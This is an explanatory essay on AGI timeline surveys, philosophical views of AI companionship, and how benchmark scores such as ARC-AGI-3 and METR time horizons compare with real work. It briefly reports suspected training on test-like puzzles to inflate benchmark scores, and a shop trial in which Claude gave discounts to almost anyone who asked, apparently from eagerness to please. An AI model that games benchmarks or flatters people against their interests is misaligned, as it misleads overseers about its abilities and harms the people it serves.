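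The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed panelists between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It used a demanding definition of AGI, under which a commercially available system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

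The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that such a system existed. The median expert's date for this, if it happened at all, was 2050. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a date of 2047.

It is easy to misread this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. The 2050 date is *conditional*, because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The experts' other answers work the same way:

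| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. A straight line between those two points gives about 2057.

The calculation is approximate because it multiplies medians that may come from different people. Suppose that on a panel of three, Anna gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Ben's figures are 80% and 10%, and Carla's are 100% and 90%. The medians are Ben's 80% and Anna's 50%, which again multiply to 40%. But multiplying each person's own answers gives a chance of AGI by 2050 of 20% for Anna, 8% for Ben and 90% for Carla, and the median of those is only 20%. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking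 the median.

The question also concerns what panelists will agree on, which may differ from what is true. The institute previously reported a forecast of panelists' future opinions as a plain probability. It corrected the wording after critics pointed this out in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

In the same survey, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters. The question was about AI's effect on people, so the answers don't show how good a companion respondents expect AI to be.

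### Whether current methods are enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked a different question for a report published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Critics of language models often cite this figure, but it doesn't imply that AGI is far off, because someone can think AGI needs a new idea and expect researchers to find it next year.

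A newer survey suggests that some researchers think this way. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, as Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. By that definition, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Yet 52.4% said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. So at least 19 of the 103 must have said that AGI needs a breakthrough while also saying it exists or expecting it within five years. With such a small sample, the percentages could easily be several points off.

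Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts for AGI on Metaculus, a site where anyone can make and revise predictions, have fallen from about 50 years away to about five. In late July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on the site predicted that the "first general AI system" would arrive in October 2032. The criteria include passing a long Turing test and assembling a model car, so the system needs some physical skill. But it doesn't have to outperform professionals in every office job, which may explain much of the 18-year gap between this forecast and the LEAP experts' forecast of 2050.

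### How past forecasts scored

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

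The benchmark forecasts were much too low. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. The median LEAP expert predicted that AI would score 14% on a test of hard programming problems for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

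AI has progressed faster in mathematics than almost anyone expected. The median researcher in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Clay Institute's. Todd put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, though formal validation could take several years.

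Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

This record is stronger evidence against forecasts that AI's abilities will improve slowly than against forecasts that AI will be slow to replace workers. But it does little to confirm the forecasts about workers, because people on both sides expected little economic change by now.

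Todd's comparison has its own bias, because he had argued publicly that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility and he chose which forecasts to discuss. By contrast, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows mostly failed predictions. It tracks 11, of which five had been settled by 4 September. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average. Together, the two sources suggest that famous optimists set their dates too early, while ordinary forecasters, including most experts, set theirs too late.

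### Expertise, selection and commercial interest

Researchers at the leading companies see new models earlier and have more access to them than academics do, but they also have more of a financial reason to believe in them. AI Impacts thinks its survey probably includes too few people from these companies, because the companies now publish less at the venues it samples. This may make the survey's dates too late. People who find the subject exciting or alarming may also be more likely to reply, which could make the dates too early.

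Some people who forecast long timelines have commercial interests. When Erdil argued for a timeline of three more decades, he was launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and he now works for Google DeepMind. AI Futures doesn't sell a model, but much of its reputation depends on forecasting short timelines.

Sarma and colleagues find it encouraging that surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people behind all three follow the same news and read one another's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues also disclose that language models drafted most of their text, which people then checked and revised.

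Nobody can yet check a forecaster's record on AGI, since no such forecast has been settled. Records on benchmarks are the nearest substitute, and they suggest moving the survey dates earlier. They can't show by how many years, because a forecaster who underestimated AI progress on FrontierMath may still be right about how long it will take to automate a hospital.

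## Three views of what a companion requires

People disagree about what a companion needs, so even with a reliable date for AGI, we wouldn't know when to expect a good artificial companion. Some researchers think building one is an engineering job of adding memory, a voice and a suitable manner to a capable model. Others think a companion needs general social intelligence, since friends may talk about anything. Still others think no ability would be enough, because a friend has to be someone who has feelings and needs and can be harmed.

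### Companionship as engineering

Yorick Wilks, a British computer scientist, led the COMPANIONS project, which the European Commission funded from November 2006 to October 2010. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Companions*, the project aimed to build a talking agent that stays with a user for long periods and knows her preferences and wishes. Wilks (2018), in *Making Information Personal*, imagined the agent as a large furry handbag that sits on the sofa beside an old person, chats for much of the day and helps with bills and medication.

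Wilks gave a Companion, which he spelled with a capital C, five features:

- It has no overriding task, so its conversation never has to stop, a point he had already made in *Is a Companion a distinctive kind of relationship with a machine?* (2010).
- It can keep talking with its user over a long period, ideally her whole life.
- It belongs to one person, knows a great deal about her and serves her interests.
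- It forms some kind of relationship with her, including aspects we would call emotional.
- It uses the internet, but is more than a way of getting online.

Much of the work he had in mind was ordinary reasoning about a person's life. One of his examples is a man who knows he married Lily before Susan but can't remember during which marriage his father died. Suppose the man has mentioned, months apart, that his father gave a speech at the first wedding and that he met Susan after the funeral. A program that kept both remarks could work out that his father died after the first wedding and before the second.

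Wilks says that Companions "will not pretend to be human at all". This makes them easier to build because, unlike a machine taking the Turing test, they don't have to fool anyone. Users may also prefer it. Wilks cites Cheepen and Monaghan, who found that excessive politeness repels people who use cash machines, since they know the machine can't mean it.

His model was the Victorian lady's companion, who lived with a wealthier woman to keep her company and entertain her. He wanted a Companion to have her discretion, wit, cheerfulness and firm control of her emotions. He thought designers might be wrong to have their systems display emotion all the time. He also doubted that a Companion needs one consistent personality. It could be harsh as a gym trainer and gentle in the evening, like "a sort of caring subcommittee" whose members share their knowledge of the user.

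In October 2007, Wilks brought computer scientists and social scientists together at Oxford to discuss such systems. *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions* (Peltu and Wilks, 2008) lists about 20 desirable features drawn from the discussion. The table groups some of them by what they depend on.

| Depends on | Features in the 2008 list |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the user | Recognises its owner; knows her needs, memories and relationships |
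| Conversation | Listens sympathetically; understands emotions and intentions; is witty when appropriate |
| Manner | Coherent and believable; cheerful about difficult problems; modest about its abilities |
| Judgement and loyalty | Trustworthy; knows what it may tell and to whom; polite, but firm if that is in the owner's interest |

Peltu and Wilks admit that many of the features are "extremely difficult even for humans". In 2008, conversation alone was a hard problem. Crook (2015), who worked on the project as a developer, describes Samuela, an animated character who could chat with users about their day at work, judge their mood from their voice and words, and give advice. Crook found that even this limited social conversation was hard to build.

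A current language model can discuss a day at work without being specially designed to, which makes the engineering view much more plausible than it was in 2008. The features in the last row are harder to add as separate parts. Will Lowe, who took part in the Oxford forum, thought a companion should be independent enough for its user to treat its advice as a real constraint, but close enough to her goals that the advice doesn't feel like an imposition. For example, a companion can easily store her request for help with drinking less, but it needs judgement to decide when to press it. It should probably object to a third glass of wine on a Tuesday, but perhaps not at her daughter's wedding.

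### Talk with no fixed subject

The argument for general social intelligence starts from the feature Wilks put first, conversation without a set task. A program that books restaurants can ignore everything except places, times and numbers of people, but a companion can't rule out any topic in advance.

Suppose a widower says, "I finally threw out the blue chair." A good reply may depend on shared history (his wife always sat in it), common sense (people often keep the belongings of the dead) and noticing the word "finally". His next remark may require different knowledge. Designers can't prepare for every combination, so they need a system that can handle new ones, and that ability is much of what people mean by general intelligence.

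Wilks describes early programs that tried to detect emotion by scoring individual words as positive or negative. They would mark "cancer" as negative even in "I have found a cure for cancer", and chatbots sometimes congratulated people on the death of a relative.

Sloman goes further in *Requirements for Artificial Companions*. He thinks even a companion without a body will sometimes need the vision, reasoning and planning of a household robot, because some users will want advice about physical actions and devices. If a man with a bad hip asks how to get a box down from a high shelf, the companion has to consider his reach, the weight of the box and what he might stand on. Sloman judged that many of these problems were beyond the AI of the time.

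Wilks also took common sense seriously, noting that John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, considered it the field's real challenge. He notes too that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in the 1960s that a machine would have to learn as people do, by growing up. In 2018, Wilks thought the question was still open. Language models have since acquired a good deal of common sense from text, which counts against Dreyfus. The engineers and their critics now disagree mainly about whether a companion still says the wrong thing because it has forgotten about the blue chair or because it remembers the chair but doesn't see why it matters.

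### Attachment to simple machines

People also become attached to machines with no social intelligence. The Tamagotchi, a Japanese toy of the 1990s, had a tiny screen showing a creature that "pined" if its owner neglected it. Wilks recalls sensible adults hurrying home to press its feed button and feeling guilty if they were late. Peltu and Wilks describe an elderly Japanese widow who kissed her talking doll, a Primo Puel, and found it a better remedy for loneliness than praying at her husband's shrine. Another woman preferred Aibo, Sony's robot dog, to a real dog because it wouldn't betray her or suddenly die. Wilks points out that real dogs make excellent companions even though they "know nothing".

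These cases show that people can find company in a machine without general intelligence, but not that a simple machine can be good company in conversation. A robot seal can't say anything tactless because it doesn't talk, but users expect a talking machine to follow what they say. Wilks himself thought it hard to relate for long to a conversational partner that knows little and remembers nothing, and he called the Tamagotchi "a brief craze".

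Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), explains their appeal differently. She argues that people feel more connected to an object when it seems to ask for their care and thrive on it. She watched a woman stroke Paro, a robot seal, and tell it that it was sad and that life was hard. The woman's son had abandoned her, and Turkle thought she was comforting herself by comforting the robot. If Turkle is right, these toys succeeded by appearing to need people, which a helpful chatbot rarely does.

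### Friends who need something from each other

Paro didn't really need comfort, and some philosophers would say this rules out friendship. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that friends wish each other well and know that they do. Nobody can be friends with wine, because it can't return the feeling and it would be absurd to wish it well. A chatbot, unlike wine, can produce kind words, but if nothing is good or bad for it, its user can't do it any good. A respondent to the survey in *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, Elon University, 2026) made a similar point: "Giving to others is a very important element in real relationships."

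Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett's 1998 paper *Friendship and the Self* adds the requirement that close friends shape each other, for instance when someone takes up opera because her friend loves it. In The Economist's *A new industry of AI companions is emerging*, Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT complains that AI friends satisfy people's desires "without preferences" of their own, which teaches people to expect too much of human friends. Designers could give a chatbot a taste for opera, and it might persuade the user to like it too, but the chatbot would lose nothing if she hated the music.

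At Oxford, Turkle drew on the philosopher Martin Buber's distinction between using something as an object and meeting it as a "Thou". She argued that an I–Thou relationship requires both sides to understand what it is to live a biological life, and that a machine counselling someone about sibling rivalry lacks this understanding because it never had a mother. Buber's own standard was looser. He thought a person could have such a relationship with a tree, so Turkle can't rely on his authority for her requirement.

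In the Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes experiments in which people received identical replies but believed that either a person or ChatGPT had written them. They valued the replies more when they thought they came from a person. Better wording couldn't have closed this gap, because the wording was already the same.

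Perry explains the result by calling empathy a *costly signal*. People have limited time and energy, so when someone gives them to you, it suggests that you can count on that person later. Suppose a close friend would sit up with you on 80% of bad nights and an acquaintance on 5%. Sitting up with you is then 16 times as likely from a close friend as from an acquaintance (80/5). A chatbot answers everyone at any hour, so its reply is equally likely whether or not you matter to it, and the ratio is 1.

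Perry also thinks people need friends who challenge them, sometimes by telling them to get out of bed or apologise. This is a weaker reason to think that no ability could make a chatbot an adequate companion, because developers can train a chatbot to disagree, though they can't train it to have given up limited free time for someone.

Peltu and Wilks respond to arguments like Turkle's by pointing out that people can benefit from a relationship even when the other person isn't paying attention. A patient may gain from a session in which the psychiatrist wasn't really listening, and a confession may bring comfort even if the priest was thinking about something else. These examples don't show that such support is friendship, and the patient might well feel cheated if she found out.

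Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School replies more practically that people do feel less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot, at least for a while. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, answers that relief gone by morning suggests an addictive product. But brief relief doesn't by itself show harm, since the fullness from a good meal also fades by morning.

Perry accepts that a chatbot's comfort can help someone who has nobody else, so her position is partly compatible with Wilks's. A Victorian lady's companion depended on her employer and had to know her place, and some households treated such women cruelly. Wilks proposed a well-informed, loyal attendant, which is much less than Aristotle meant by a friend.

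### How many people use chatbots for company

Estimates depend heavily on the question's wording. The Elon survey, which the polling firm YouGov carried out in May 2026, produced the largest figure. Pew Research Center (2026) asked narrower questions in February.

| Survey of US adults | What people said they used chatbots for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Elon University | At least one of seven purposes in the past six months: amusing themselves, sharing thoughts and experiences, advice on personal matters, companionship when lonely, discussing feelings, roleplay, romantic chat | 27% of internet users |
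| Pew | "For emotional support or advice" | 10% of all adults |
| Pew | "For companionship" | 4% of all adults |

The 27% includes people who used a chatbot only for entertainment. Across the whole group, 66% had used one for entertainment, 32% to discuss feelings and 20% when lonely. That works out to about 9% of internet users for feelings and 5% for loneliness, close to Pew's figures.

The wording of a question also affects how many people call AI a friend. When Elon asked the 27% directly whether AI was a friend, 31% of them said yes. In the full results of the same survey, Rainie and Husser (2026) report that only 17% described AI as "somewhat like a friend or confidante" when they could also choose "mostly a tool" with some friendly conversations. Another 45% called it just a tool. In this group, 59% preferred talking with friends and family and 11% preferred talking with AI, though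 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being.

Few of these people rely on software designed for companionship. In the past six months, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI. They are much younger than the users Wilks imagined. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 7% of adults under 30 use AI for companionship, compared with 1% of those aged 65 and over.

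### Evidence for and against each view

A year-long trial could test the engineering view by giving some people an ordinary chatbot and others the same model with lasting memory, a good voice and a suitable manner. The results would support the view if these additions made the chatbot nearly as good at conversation as a human visitor who had known the user for as long, and would count against it if the improved chatbot remembered the facts of people's lives but kept missing why they mattered.

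Such failures would support the view that companionship needs general social intelligence, especially if more capable models with the same memory made fewer of them. It would be evidence against the view if a modest model with excellent notes did as well as a far more capable one. Strong attachment to a companion wouldn't be evidence for either side, since people also became strongly attached to their Tamagotchis.

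Perry could repeat her experiment with people who have used a companion for a year. If these people still valued the same words less from a machine, that would support her account of empathy. If the difference disappeared and they did as well as people with close human friends, reciprocity would matter less to well-being than she believes. Neither result would show whether the companion was a friend in Aristotle's sense. That would require evidence that things can go well or badly for the machine itself, and scientists have no agreed way to detect this.

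## Whether test results carry over to ordinary work and the physical world

People who expect AGI in a few years and people who expect it to take decades mostly accept the same test scores. They disagree about how well AI performs outside tests, where the goal may be vague, the job can change halfway through, and a mistake may go unnoticed for weeks. They had little evidence about this until 2026, when AI companies began publishing how often their models succeed at the companies' own work. The success rates are much lower than many people had expected from the benchmarks.

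### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 uses 135 games to test how a system copes with something new. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, click on a square or undo its last move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment, guess what counts as winning and plan how to achieve it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar pictures so that general knowledge would be of little help (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The foundation keeps 110 of the games private.

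A level's score is roughly (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a typical successful person needed and a is the number the AI needed. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the levels are worth 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the total. Suppose an AI completes the first three levels with twice as many actions as people need and then gets stuck. It earns a quarter of the credit for each, which comes to 10% for the game. If it had needed only as many actions as people on those levels, it would have earned 40%.

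Scores rose from near zero in about six months. The table shows results on the private games with the standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface.

| When in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Middle of the year | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

In the spring, models often identified what a single key did but couldn't work out how the game worked. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. That level could be finished despite the mistake, but the second required the character to push things and match shapes, and the model never recovered. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for a version of Breakout.

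Astra's score makes it hard to defend the view that such failures are a sign of "fundamental limitations" in combining rules, at least for puzzles of this kind. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) took that view in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, after comparing 82 approaches across the ARC tests and finding that every type of system did much worse on each harder version.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. The foundation excluded games that fewer people finished, and many people failed. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. If that is about right, Astra plays these games better than most people do.

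### Two scores for one model

Astra's other score, 99.9%, came from a harness that ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, which is built around OpenAI's own method of managing context. It preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises older material instead of deleting it. The standard harness returns a record of past moves and any notes the model wrote, but it discards the private reasoning after every action. According to OpenAI, it also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore has to work out much of the game again at each turn.

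Changing the harness affects the score more than changing the model's reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. OpenAI had seen the same pattern in July, when retained reasoning and summaries raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

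Neither setting gives the model any information about the games, so the higher score shows that Astra could work out nearly all of them when the software let it keep its earlier reasoning. Keeping that reasoning arguably also makes the comparison with people fairer, since people remember what they were thinking one move ago. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should manage with only the notes it chooses to write.

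The standard score is better for comparing companies. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

A score achieved with a harness designed for particular games is much weaker evidence. With a harness built by researchers who knew some of the public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers had supplied part of the intelligence, and that part didn't transfer to the second game.

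Developers could also train a model on thousands of games they made to resemble the test. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct code for the puzzles' colours without being given it. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 were designed to differ from the public ones, which makes such training less useful but still possible.

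Astra became eight times as good at unfamiliar games as the model it replaced, but it did not become much better across the board. TNW reports that Astra at first scored no higher than its predecessor on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. It improved at long pieces of office-style work and invented fewer facts, but it got worse at customer support for banks, at reasoning over long documents and on a test weighted by economic value.

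ARC Prize doesn't claim that results on its games carry over to ordinary work. The games always respond to the same action in the same way, and each has a definite end. Customers in a shop don't always respond the same way, and dealing with them has no definite end.

### How METR turns success rates into hours

ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a system learns a small world, while METR's time horizon measures how long a task it can finish. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the model's chance of success is 50%.

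The horizon measures difficulty, so it doesn't mean that the model works for h hours. The model may finish a six-hour task in ten minutes.

The same curve explains why horizons at 50% and 80% are so far apart. For p to be 80%, (t/h)ᵇ must equal 1/4. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if b is smaller, the gap is wider. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in spring 2026. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its 80% horizon at about 4 hours. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the model would fail at half of jobs that long, though an employer who hears "sixteen hours" may expect two days of dependable work.

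Even an 80% success rate is low for many purposes. On the same curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would reach 99% only on tasks that take people about 10 minutes (16 hours divided by 99). This is an extrapolation, because METR has few tasks and runs from which to estimate such a high rate, but it shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of people who succeeded at a task and leaves out those who gave up or got it wrong. A task that one expert finished in three hours and two others failed therefore counts as a three-hour task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28–47%. Another plausible kind of error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time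 changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The speed of improvement on these tasks is therefore much better established than any one model's horizon.

A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. So raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

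By early 2026, METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports that it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The suite had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long they would take a person instead of timing someone. If a rival model had scored 20 hours with a similarly wide interval, the scores would not have shown which was better. In May, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

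METR released a new version of its test in November, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report rapid improvement but add that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks help, but somebody has to spend weeks on each one to establish how long it takes a human, and a newer model may be out by then.

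### Small errors and long jobs

Long tasks are hard partly because they offer more chances to go wrong. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, had more trouble stringing steps together than completing individual steps.

A system that is 99% reliable at each step gets through 100 independent steps only 37% of the time. It has an even chance of getting through 69 steps and an 80% chance of getting through 22. So even in this simple case, the 80% horizon is less than a third of the 50% horizon.

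If the system notices nine out of ten of its mistakes and repeats those steps until they look right, only about one step in 1,000 stays wrong. Its chance of finishing 100 steps rises to about 90%, and its 50% horizon grows tenfold, to nearly 700 steps, although it is no better at any single step. If it notices only half its mistakes, it finishes 100 steps about 60% of the time. A modest improvement in checking makes much longer jobs possible, which may be one reason horizons have grown so fast.

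But the system needs some sign that it has made a mistake, such as a program crashing. It may not get one when a supplier takes offence and stops replying. Errors also tend not to be independent in practice. If an AI misunderstands what a customer wants, every later step may be wrong, and checking each step against the misunderstood request will not reveal the problem.

### Work inside AI companies

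The best evidence on real tasks comes from OpenAI, which estimates how often its agents complete its own researchers' work without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these rates:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Supporters of both views can cite this table. The agents' success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled from March to October, which is very fast progress. But in October they still failed at more than half of the tasks that take a person an afternoon, even though benchmarks had by then suggested that they could do jobs lasting days.

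Naam, a technology writer, makes the sceptical argument in detail. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and about 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A rough check supports his OpenAI figure. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's October success rates, using three and six hours to represent the two ranges of task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes.

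The 80% figure is so low because success at OpenAI falls only slowly as tasks get longer, so length explains much less of the difficulty than it does on METR's benchmark. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis, and reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

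The way human times were obtained probably explains some, but not all, of the 33-fold difference between benchmarks and real work. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and someone who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. A job that takes a newcomer ten hours might take OpenAI's own engineer one. The human times in OpenAI's data are also estimates.

Naam also argues that AI's ability is growing more slowly on real tasks than on benchmarks. His evidence for this is more limited, because it covers only June to October at one company. It still counts against assuming that a benchmark horizon of 30 hours means an employee can hand over 30 hours of work to AI.

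METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its earlier rate, which suggests that AI's abilities do carry over beyond tests, since AI could hardly speed up research if it failed at everything else. But companies have also been spending more, and Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that extra spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. AI can also be very useful to researchers despite failing often, if they can quickly recognise and discard the failures.

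### Jobs that call for judgement

Agents do worst when success is hard to define. METR's November tasks included designing a new test of AI ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they kept improving rapidly at tasks a computer can mark.

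The same division appears in research work. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, and the authors may have preferred their own approach. But they had already worked on the questions themselves, so they were well placed to notice when an experiment ran correctly but didn't answer them.

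Computer use falls between a clearly defined test and an untidy job. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. If a morning's work consisted of three similar tasks with independent outcomes, Astra would complete all three about 38% of the time (0.726³). Astra is faster than Sol, which helps if someone is available to check the result and ask for another attempt.

A few trials have put agents in charge of real work. In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people restocked the fridge. The shop lost money. Claude turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing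 to please.

The company tried again later that year with newer models, better tools and rules that made Claude check costs before quoting a price. The shop mostly stopped losing money, but Claude remained gullible. It was ready to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price until someone told it that American law forbids trading onion futures. The improvement came partly from better models and partly from people who had studied the earlier mistakes, so it is hard to know how Claude would do in a business nobody had prepared for it.

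In another trial, the AI Village, several agents each had a computer and shared a group chat. They raised about $2,000 for charity in spring 2025, and in June they persuaded 23 people to come to a park in San Francisco for a reading of a story they had written. A competent student could have organised the reading in a few days. The agents had suggestions from spectators, and a human volunteer helped at the event.

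Those agents are well over a year old and far weaker than Astra. Wiblin (2026) describes newer trials in a real café and shop, where AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He considers the difference between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Each trial involves one business, with no human manager running an identical one for comparison, so a loss may be due to the AI manager or the location.

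### Cars and household robots

If Yann LeCun is right that AI lacks a model of the physical world, machines should do badly outside the computer. Driving once seemed to confirm this, but it no longer clearly does. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis and reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas in early 2026. Waymo researchers (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving in the same places and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The company has an interest in the result, and serious crashes are rare enough to make the exact percentage uncertain, but a car with no grasp of its surroundings could not have driven nearly this safely.

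Unlike human drivers, Waymo's cars work only in areas the company has prepared, and they can request advice from remote staff in confusing situations. In December 2025 a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights. The cars were designed to treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation first. The staff received so many requests at once that they fell behind, and cars stopped in the street. Remote help had worked well while the cars' difficulties were independent of one another, but the power cut gave many cars the same difficulty.

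LeCun is right that no car can yet drive anywhere a person can, but that is a narrower claim than saying machines cannot handle the physical world. The main difficulty has shifted from following a road to coping with rare events. This progress took a long time, since Google started its self-driving car project in 2009.

A household robot has a harder job than a self-driving car because it has to handle objects, not mainly avoid them. Homes also have no equivalent of lanes, signs and traffic laws, and every kitchen is different. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a robot on recordings from about 100 homes, along with other data. Although it often made mistakes, the robot could then put away dishes and make beds in homes that were not in its training data, a kind of transfer to new places that sceptics had doubted.

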